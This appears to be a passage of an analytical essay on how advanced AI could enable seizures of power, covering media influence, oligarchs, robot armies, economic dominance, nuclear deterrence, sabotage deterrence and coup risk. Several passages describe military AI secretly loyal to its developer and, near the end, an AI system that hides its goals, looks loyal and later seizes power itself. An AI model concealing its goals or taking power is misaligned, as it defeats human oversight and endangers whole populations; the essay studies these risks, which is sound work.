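The effect of owning media depends on how many other sources people have. In Russia's parliamentary election of 1999, only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places that could receive NTV with similar places that couldn't, and estimated that the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Americans had more choice when Fox News arrived on local cable systems in the late 1990s. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) estimated that the channel raised the Republican vote in the 2000 presidential election by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

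Competition between outlets is thus the main check on a media owner. Musk owns X, one of the largest social networks, and most of his candidates lost anyway. An AI company may not need to buy a newspaper or a channel, because many people already ask its chatbot about the news. The chatbot's answers are also private, so rivals might not know what to contradict. If most people in a country relied on one company's AI, the company's owner could have influence closer to NTV's than to Fox News's.

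### A supplier the state can't replace

Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, when it planned a drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea in 2022. Musk refused an emergency request to switch the service on there, saying that doing so would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He could hinder the attack by refusing, but he couldn't command Ukrainian soldiers, whereas the maker of secretly loyal military AI might be able to command the AI.

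Suppliers often depend on the state as well. When President Trump threatened Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA needed to take astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. SpaceX would have lost one of its most important customers if he had carried it out.

A state can protect itself by having a second AI supplier ready. The US agencies that quickly dropped Anthropic in 2026 don't seem to have depended heavily on Claude. Agencies could become more dependent if one company pulled far ahead. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a company could prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects. The restrictions would be easiest to defend if the company presented them as safety rules, and some might be good safety rules.

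### The Russian oligarchs

In early 1996 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was polling in single digits and seemed likely to lose that year's election to a Communist, Gennady Zyuganov. A few businessmen, the oligarchs, had just acquired large state companies cheaply in return for loans to the government. A Communist president might have taken the companies back, so the oligarchs paid for Yeltsin's campaign. Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky, who controlled two of the main television channels, used them to support him. Yeltsin won, and Berezovsky and another oligarch, Vladimir Potanin, received government posts.

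They had much less influence over his successor, Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000. Police jailed Gusinsky for three days that June. He gave up his media company, which included NTV, and left the country. Berezovsky soon went abroad too. Other oligarchs could keep their fortunes if they stayed out of politics, but Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest of them, kept funding opposition parties. In October 2003, armed agents arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. The government sent his oil company, Yukos, enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production unit, which the state company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

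The oligarchs had used two of the four methods, campaign money and media, and for a few years they were very successful. But they did not control the police and had only helped to choose the man who did. They also didn't defend one another, perhaps because each hoped to keep his own company by staying quiet.

Putin could do this partly because Russian courts cooperated. American judges would protect a company better, and an owner with better AI might foresee the danger sooner than Khodorkovsky did. Neither would help the owner much against a government willing to ignore the courts, unless he had force of his own.

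### Private armies

Yevgeny Prigozhin, another rich Russian, did have an army. In June 2023 the defence ministry was about to put the fighters of his mercenary company, Wagner, under its own contracts. Prigozhin's men seized a military headquarters in the south and drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop them, but no senior commander publicly joined them. Prigozhin turned back in exchange for a promise of safety, and died two months later when his plane crashed.

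Wagner had grown so large because the Russian state wanted it to and, by Putin's account, paid for it. Building a private army normally takes many people a long time, and Davidson and colleagues argue that a government that didn't want one would notice it and shut it down long before it could challenge the national army.

They think AI could remove that protection. In their scenario, a company automates AI research, then other office work and finally physical work, until it has replaced all its employees. It makes years of technical progress in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise military and government leaders. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

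Almost everything before the last order could be legal and public. The company would only have to hide that it was converting its factories to make weapons, and its human workers, who might have revealed this, would already be gone.

### What the robot factories would need

This scenario requires automated research to design the weapons, robots that can do nearly all factory work, and a supply chain that keeps delivering. A company could meet the first condition and still depend on people to make its motors, batteries and explosives, and any of those people might report an unusual order.

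Materials are a serious obstacle even for a company with perfect robots. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which many small electric motors need. When it restricted exports in 2025, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago car plant for about a week. The company's factories would also need a lot of electricity, which a government could cut off unless the company had its own power stations.

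Large factories are hard to hide. In 2021 researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find more than a hundred missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert. But pictures of a robot factory might not show what the robots were making, so the government would need inspectors who could go inside.

The time needed to convert factories to weapons production depends on the weapon. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach one aircraft an hour until 1944, even with the US government's full support. Small drones are far simpler, and Ukraine reported making more than a million of them in 2024. The company in the story would already have factories, so it might need weeks for drones, but tanks or aircraft would probably take much longer.

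The government may respond too slowly if it relies on a lawsuit. The US case against Google over its search monopoly took nearly five years from the first complaint to a ruling on remedies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But a police raid takes hours, so the chief executive has to finish his weapons before anyone in government sees a reason for one. A monopoly case that threatens to break up his company makes this harder by drawing attention to it.

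Even after a successful attack, he would have to deal with army units outside the capital and foreign suppliers, and he would have no lawful claim to office. A president could build a private force with fewer of these problems. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a head of state or a senior officer might abuse procurement to build a personal guard. The state would then pay for the robots, and officials who noticed them might assume that somebody had approved them.

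### When a state needs its citizens less

AI wealth could also weaken the checks on a government that never planned to seize power. A state that depends on taxing its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. Davidson and colleagues warn that a state funded by taxes on AI companies might lose this incentive, as some oil states have, and that its citizens would be less able to resist a coup. Political scientists call this problem in oil states the resource curse.

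The United States is far from that position. If all of OpenAI's $70 billion in revenue were profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would bring in $14.7 billion, enough for about 18 hours of federal spending. Taxes on people's incomes and wages bring in over $4 trillion a year, more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Replacing them at the same 21% rate would take about $20 trillion of profit, equal to roughly two-thirds of GDP. A higher tax rate would lower that figure, but AI would still have to do much of the work that people are now paid for.

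The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested this was because their governments tax little, spend generously and can afford strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that other differences between countries can produce such results. They followed the same countries over time, some of them since 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

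Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over foreign oil companies and began to keep most of the profits. If they are right, who receives the money from AI matters a great deal. A state that lets private companies keep their profits still needs taxpayers, but it also has to deal with very rich companies.

Oil also seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Venezuela is a counterexample, but even there the government needed workers to produce the oil. They joined a strike against President Chávez in December 2002 that cut production drastically for weeks. He dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in power, but the oil company lost much of its expertise. If AI systems had done their work, the workers could not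 have cut production by striking.

Even a ruler with oil money needs people to keep order. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised his subjects about $130 billion in benefits and announced 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. A ruler with automated police would have less reason to offer either.

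## Domination of other nations by one state or project

A ruler with automated police might be able to ignore his own citizens, but he would still face more than 190 other governments, some with nuclear weapons.

### How domination differs from a coup

People who stage a coup try to capture institutions that the whole country already obeys, but no comparable institution commands the world's armies. A coup can succeed because most officers stay in barracks, whereas a foreign country stays independent if nobody does anything. An army also has much less reason to hold back against a foreign invader than against its own countrymen in a coup.

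A state could dominate others without governing them if it were too powerful for them to refuse its important demands. A coup in the country with the strongest AI could make this more likely. Davidson considers an economic version in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A lawful US government that wanted to leave every other country behind would have to shut out friendly democracies and stop American companies from selling AI abroad, which would reduce national income. Companies, voters and Congress would probably object. A small group that had seized power and ran the government and economy with obedient AI could cut off other countries without their agreement.

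Such a group might also be more willing to use force. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that this was partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. Rulers who no longer faced elections would have less reason to worry about public opposition.

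### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could dominate others through economic growth without threatening anyone or breaking any treaty, but it would have to grow much faster than the others for years, keep them from copying its technology, and avoid being attacked in the meantime.

Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, about the American share today. The rest of the world then produces three dollars for each of its dollars. At 90%, the country would produce nine dollars for each dollar from elsewhere, so it needs a 27-fold gain relative to everyone else (9 ÷ 1/3). If it grows 30% a year and the others grow 3%, the number of years t satisfies

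(1.30 / 1.03)^t = 27, which gives t ≈ 14.

If it grows 100% a year, it needs about five years. These times are very sensitive to how fast the other countries grow.

| Leader's growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 30% | 20% | 14 | 41 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 | 11 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes an example close to the lower rate. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and use three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number grows by about 32% a year. Davidson thinks physical capital might double in about a year once AI reaches human level, which is close to the higher rate.

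The world economy has never grown at anything like these rates. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. One counterargument he considered was that a few unautomated tasks could hold back everything else. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

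### Why a small lead might grow

With steady growth, a country that follows the leader's path some years later always has the same fraction of the leader's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this changes if the growth rate itself keeps rising, which they call super-exponential growth. In their example, a follower's output at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time further along the same curve. The leader's output is then larger by a factor of

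e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1),

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The follower makes no mistakes and never falls further behind in time, but its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. The example doesn't say whether a unit of time is a month or a decade, and real output can't accelerate forever.

Davidson, who works at Forethought with MacAskill and Moorhouse, extends this argument and then considers objections to it. The first is that if countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, so a country with 25% of world output would fall behind the other 75% if they traded with one another. It would first have to pass 50% to pull ahead. He thinks the United States might, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar gain relative to the rest of the world would take the US from 25% to about 73%.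 The US and its allies together already have more than half.

Unlike a single country, however, a bloc could later split, with some members leaving others behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together.

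Shared supply chains are another obstacle, and the one for advanced chips is especially hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would still leave a leader with more than half of what remained. But the leader might lose a larger share of its output than the others, since its growth would depend most on chips. If the leader produced 60% of world output and its output fell to a third while the others' fell only to a half, the leader would produce no more than the others combined.

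Several countries share control of the chip supply, but this restrains a leader only if they are willing to use that control against him. So far they have mostly sided with the United States. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined it in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A coup in the United States might change their minds, but they would have to act before the new rulers had stockpiled chips or built their own chipmaking equipment.

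Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of inventions by copying, trade and theft. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computation. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. Their systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots and collect the taxes on them. But a company that had automated its research would employ few people who could leak its methods or spy for a rival.

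He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This lead might be temporary, since other countries could catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. The leader could prevent that by using its advantage to claim resources nobody owns yet, especially in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

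A single company would find all this much harder. In Davidson's example, it starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before its rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion of physical capital, it would have to double its own capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He considers that unlikely, though less so than when he first wrote the piece.

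### Disarming a nuclear rival

Wealth gives a country little power over a nuclear state. A country with 90% of world output would be nine times as rich as all the others combined, but Winter-Levy notes that the US economy is already about 15 times Russia's, an even larger ratio. The United States and South Korea together are 1,000 times as rich as North Korea and still can't make it comply on matters it cares about.

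Russia and North Korea can resist domination because an attacker has to fear nuclear retaliation. To remove that threat, the attacker would have to destroy all their nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down any missiles they launched.

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 99% chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of sinking each one. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

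AI could make nuclear forces easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. But Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, because the defender can respond cheaply. It can hang netting over roads, build decoy launchers or play recorded submarine noise underwater, none of which requires good AI. Britain's submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed.

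In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that these defences have held mainly because beating them costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side buying interceptors goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage reverses. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a leader in AI might be able to afford dense networks of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

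Pimpale's own figures make a saving that large look difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. He thinks it could, because some parts are expensive mostly because of design and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

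Speed matters as well as cost. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and have years to respond, but they might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that a state already collected. Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress could create dangerous periods when one side's weapons are exposed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, goes further and argues that nuclear weapons would protect states without comparable AI only temporarily.

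How certain an attacker must be also depends on who is deciding. Many scholars believe that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons is nearly useless, since the rest could still devastate the attacker's cities. But US policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A ruler who had seized power, and whose machines would keep working after retaliation, might accept losses that no elected government would.

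Even reliable nuclear deterrence leaves much of the world unprotected. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that America's nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's survival. A state with far better AI could win such wars and dominate countries without nuclear weapons, while leaving nuclear states alone. Winning a war doesn't guarantee control afterwards, as the United States learned in Afghanistan. But American voters grew tired of that war partly because soldiers were dying, and an occupier using robots would lose fewer soldiers.

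### Countries that depend on the leader's AI

The leader might be able to dominate other countries without defeating them, but only if they ran essential services on its AI and had no adequate substitute. The leader's government would also need enough control over its AI companies to make them cut off a customer or change what the systems do.

The US government wants other countries to buy American AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which put some countries far ahead of others, and lists "establishing global dominance through technology exports" as one of the administration's aims. Selling the most AI is a commercial goal and is far from controlling the buyers, but it could create the first of those conditions.

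In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court. The court had other suppliers to turn to, and it later decided to replace some of Microsoft's software with a German alternative.

Even dependence on something vital may give the supplier less power than it expects. Germany got about 55% of its imported gas from Russia in 2021. When Russia stopped most deliveries in 2022, Germany found other suppliers, at great expense, and kept supporting Ukraine. A country could replace AI software faster than gas pipelines if another company's models, or open ones a few months behind, were good enough. The country would be in a much worse position if it had already dismissed the officials whose work the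 AI did.

Unlike a gas supplier, an AI supplier could also dominate a customer country through a coup. If the country bought military or administrative systems that were secretly loyal to the supplier's leader, the leader could use them to put a friendly general in power, and the general could then take control of local institutions.

### Sabotage of a rival's project

States that expect to fall hopelessly behind may attack the leader's AI project first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. The main trigger for acting on the threat would be fully automated AI research. A state could start with spying and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last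 resort. Data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, so a state can find and hit them.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of MAIM. Researchers at RAND objected that its threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A state should therefore carry on, since the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival that carried on would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This means the threat has to include something worse than losing the project, which brings back the risk of war that MAIM is supposed to reduce. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race creates this risk with or without MAIM.

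Sabotage also has to happen in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that such plans depend on states being able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. One critic thinks automated research might produce such AI within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not whether people or AI systems are doing the research inside. Once a rival has trained a model and copied it elsewhere, bombing the data centre may achieve little.

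Foreign sabotage could restrain a group that had seized power at home, since it doesn't depend on domestic courts or officers. But the threat of sabotage would give a president a good reason to declare an emergency and put all AI development under his protection.

### The United States and China in 2026

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Epoch AI's scores support this estimate, putting DeepSeek about eight months behind OpenAI in April 2026. That comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so the American lead may have been longer by late 2026.

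China is stronger in other respects. It makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, which would help if domination depended on building robots and power stations quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they can save more and ignore environmental rules. China also had about 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the US, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all racing to adopt AI.

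The value of an eight-month lead depends on how fast the economy can grow. Suppose the American and Chinese economies start out equal and China follows the American growth path eight months later. If output grows 30% a year, the American economy will be 19% larger than China's. If output doubles every year, it will be 59% larger, and if it doubles every month, it will be 256 times as large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months and severely erode checks on power between states, though it stresses how uncertain this is. A lead in research would become a lead in output only if factories and power stations also grew at that speed, and China would have those eight months to copy, negotiate or attack.

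## Where a seizure is plausible, and the case against

The countries with the strongest AI have had very few coups, and most countries with many coups have very little AI. American soldiers have never overthrown their government, while soldiers in Burkina Faso overthrew theirs twice in 2022. How much danger AI adds depends on what has protected the safer countries so far and whether AI would remove that protection.

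### What predicts a coup

In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup*, four public administration students at the London School of Economics tested the usual explanations for coups on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. They found that the armed forces' influence in government was the best predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the previous five years added about ten percentage points to a country's predicted risk. Past coups show officers that seizing power is possible and weaken the institutions that might prevent the next attempt.

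More than 90% of coups happened outside democracies, and governments that rig elections were especially vulnerable. Their opponents don't accept the results, and officers can expect little resistance if they remove a leader whom few people consider legitimate. Such a leader also lacks the surveillance and patronage that protect a full autocrat.

Older research found a larger role for poverty. John Londregan and Keith Poole (1990) found that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries in their data as in the richest. The LSE students found that poverty, inflation and growth were weak predictors on their own. Both findings on poverty could be right, because poor countries also tend to have powerful armies and weak institutions, and income adds little to a model that already includes those. The result on growth is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann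 and Stefan Voigt (2016) tested 66 possible causes of coups, and slow growth was one of the few that held up, along with earlier coups and other political violence. The students think economic trouble becomes dangerous mainly when a government can no longer pay its soldiers.

Their oddest result is that countries where judges constrained the executive more had a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that ruling groups often use the courts as a weapon, but that fits poorly, because a court that serves the ruler doesn't constrain him and should score low. Perhaps leaders who have subdued the judges have usually subdued the generals too, which would explain why countries with weak courts have fewer coups. The result could also be a statistical accident, since strong courts and fair elections usually occur together and a model can't easily separate their effects. In any case, we can't conclude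 much from it about whether courts stop self-coups or executive aggrandizement.

The students' forecasts are useful for little more than deciding which countries to watch. Haiti's predicted probability of a coup in 2024 was only about 0.3, but that was 1.57 standard deviations above the country's own average, and an event the students counted as a coup followed within weeks. If risk followed a normal distribution, a country would exceed that level by chance about one year in 17, so a list of 150 countries would produce about nine such warnings a year.

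The models did not predict the attacks on the US Capitol in January 2021 or on Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students reply that data on armies and institutions can't reveal crises that grow out of political rhetoric and weakening electoral norms. That is fair, but an AI-assisted seizure of power in a rich democracy could well begin with such a crisis.

### What has protected rich democracies

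Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Davidson and colleagues argue that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If that were the only reason, an automated army could remove the protection completely. But LSE adds that voters can remove a bad leader, which gives officers less reason to do it, and that other countries punish coups with sanctions and isolation.

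In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, and so many refused to follow the generals that the revolt collapsed within days. The appeal would have had no effect on robots that took orders only from the generals. But the generals held Algiers but not Paris, so even with robots they would have had much more to do to seize power in France.

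Foreign pressure against a coup may also depend on people who can refuse to join it. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 election, he discussed a draft decree for overturning the result with the heads of the armed forces. According to testimony at his trial, the army and air force commanders refused to support it, while the navy commander offered his troops. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025, though he denies planning a coup. The Financial Times reported that American officials had spent about a year urging Brazil's generals and politicians to respect the election. Any effect this had must have come through people such as the two commanders, whose agreement a president with enough loyal machines would not have needed.

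Elections also protect a country by giving officers less reason to stage a coup. AI doesn't remove that protection, but elections never gave the same protection against a president who is about to lose one. Milan Svolik (2015) found that new democracies become much safer from military coups if they survive long enough, but not from takeovers by their elected leaders. Rich democracies have therefore been well protected against military coups but less well against takeovers by presidents.

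Much of the protection against a seizure of power by force thus seems to come from people refusing to take part, and automated forces could remove it. A rich economy also needs millions of skilled people to keep working after a coup. To remove that protection, AI would have to replace far more people than it would to replace soldiers.

### Weak checks, little AI

In a fragile state, plotters may need only a few officers and the presidential guard, so AI can't save them much labour. Such a state also has few automated weapons to capture. If a ministry keeps its records on paper, a ruler has to pay people to digitize them before a language model can take over the ministry's work.

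A ruler can buy some of this technology abroad. Cameras, drones and the software that runs them are all for sale, and a small automated guard around one palace would cost much less than an automated army. But he would depend on a foreign supplier for repairs and updates, and the supplier's government might come to prefer another ruler.

AI could add about as much coup risk in a rich democracy as in a fragile state, even if the democracy's risk grew by a much larger factor. As an invented example, suppose AI raises a fragile state's annual chance of a successful coup from 5% to 6%, and a rich democracy's from 0.1% to 1%. The democracy's risk has grown tenfold and the fragile state's by a fifth, but the increases are nearly equal, at 0.9 and 1 percentage points. A seizure in the democracy would also matter more to other countries if it gave the new ruler control of frontier AI.

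| Route | Rich democracy with frontier AI | Fragile state |
|---|---|---|
| Army that obeys one leader | Possible once the army automates, unless the legislature sets rules first | Possible only with imported machines, probably a small guard |
| Secret loyalty in military AI | More plausible here, because the developers are here | Possible through a foreign supplier |
| Hacking of automated forces | Possible later, against defenders who also have strong AI | Few machines to capture |
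| Private robot army | Possible only if a company can automate factories and supply chains | Local companies lack the industry, but a foreign one might bring machines in |
| Military coup with AI advice or hacking | Unlikely while officers expect one another to refuse | More plausible here, though officers often manage without AI |
| Executive aggrandizement or self-coup | Probably the most plausible route in the near term | Plausible, but AI adds less where the state has few digital records |

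Countries between these extremes may be more exposed to executive aggrandizement than either. Many middle-income states have digital tax and police records, elections the government can tilt, and courts it can pack. Their leaders can do a great deal with commercially available AI.

### What the sceptics dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of the idea that AI will suddenly transform society. They want people to treat AI as a "normal technology", meaning a powerful general-purpose one such as electricity. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that its transformative effects will unfold over decades.

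According to BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they consider concentrated power and democratic erosion far more plausible risks than superintelligence. So they have more reason to doubt a scenario in which a chief executive has a secret drone army than one in which a president uses AI to harass newspapers.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three views. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" holds that people will lose control of it. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work without letting one actor prevail over all others. A group could use superintelligence to seize and keep power only if the dominance doctrine is right, because the AI must be strong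 enough to defeat a state and still obey. But automating a tax office or palace guard doesn't require superintelligence, so someone who accepts the replacement doctrine can still worry about several routes to a seizure of power.

### Rivals with the same AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier. The core techniques for building AI are well known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan direct this argument at governments that want to restrict AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could keep a monopoly on frontier AI long enough to seize power.

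A few months could be enough if automated research made progress much faster. Davidson and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on speed, which is that even if everyone can use the same model, a few people may control most of the computing power that runs it. Suppose a president's agency runs a million copies of a model and an opposition party can afford only a thousand copies of the same one. The agency can investigate every judge and donor in the country, while the party can investigate only some of them.

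The rapid spread of AI also doesn't change who commands automated forces. If the army's robots obey only the president, his opponents could have better AI than he does and still have no way to stop them. Rapid spread is therefore a strong objection to scenarios that require a lasting lead in hacking or strategy, but a weak one to scenarios in which a leader already controls automated forces.

### Slow institutions

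Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability overnight by giving people access to it, but diffusion, in which people change how they work, usually takes much longer. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

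oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes survey figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much work they use it for still matters. For example, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil is open to the whole department, but access alone is little evidence of how much of the department's work AI does.

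Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that an entire army or civil service will automate within a few years, but a plotter may need to automate only one brigade near the capital, or the office that checks candidates' papers. A leader can also order changes that no ordinary organization would choose. Many of the barriers to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are rules about safety, liability and professional conduct, which a leader who is removing the limits on his power may also remove.

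Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. This helps a hacker or an AI company much more than a general, because a general can't use robots to close parliament until the army has bought them.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear on a plotter's chances. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only barely, because the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The persuasion prediction looks weaker, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people to give about three times as much of a small bonus to charity as professional canvassers did. But donating a few pence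 is a very mild form of acting against one's interests, and nobody has tested AI on an officer's decision to commit treason.

Their broader argument is that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI can't overcome them by improving itself. They concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but their argument could still hold unless faster research also speeds up change in ministries, factories and armies.

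### Force and legitimacy

Intelligence alone can't hold a bridge or make a population accept a new government. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers who assume that human-level AI could dissolve any human institution. Institutions consist largely of what people expect of one another, and a plotter can't change those expectations just by computing new ones.

Myanmar shows that a coup can succeed and still leave its leaders unable to control the country because too few people will cooperate with them. The army arrested the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021 and took the capital almost without a fight. Doctors, railway workers and bank staff then went on strike, and many opponents took up arms. By the end of 2024 the army had lost control of much of the country, despite having plenty of weapons.

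The generals nevertheless stayed in power, so a regime can survive for years without legitimacy if enough soldiers keep fighting for it. Robots could do that fighting without believing in the regime, but they would be less useful for reopening banks and hospitals.

This objection applies most strongly to a company or a few colonels, who would start with no accepted right to rule. An elected president starts with legitimacy that he can use up gradually, and many officials will keep obeying him until they are sure that he has broken the law.

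### Would a plotter trust his AI?

A plotter who replaces people with AI systems has to be confident that the systems will do what he wants in a situation he can't rehearse. They may refuse, because their developer trained them not to help with coups. They may also have goals of their own, and he would be giving them enough power to defeat a state.

Suppose he thinks his plan has a 70% chance of working if the AI is loyal, and a 70% chance that it is. His overall chance is then

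0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

A plotter with as much to lose as to gain needs at least a 50% chance of success, so he should hold back. If he raises his estimate of the AI's loyalty to 90%, his chance of success rises to 63% and he should go ahead.

Distrust of AI protects the state only if plotters see reasons for it. An AI system that hid its own goals would look loyal, and Davidson and colleagues think a coup with such a system might well succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. The people most likely to attempt a coup are also those who trust their AI most, whether or not they are right to. If twenty executives and officials could each attempt one, caution among nineteen of them would do little to protect the state when the last one trusted their AI.

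Human accomplices are unreliable too. In the earlier example, a plan known to 20 advisers was more likely than not to leak, so a plotter might reasonably prefer an AI system with a 30% chance of failing.

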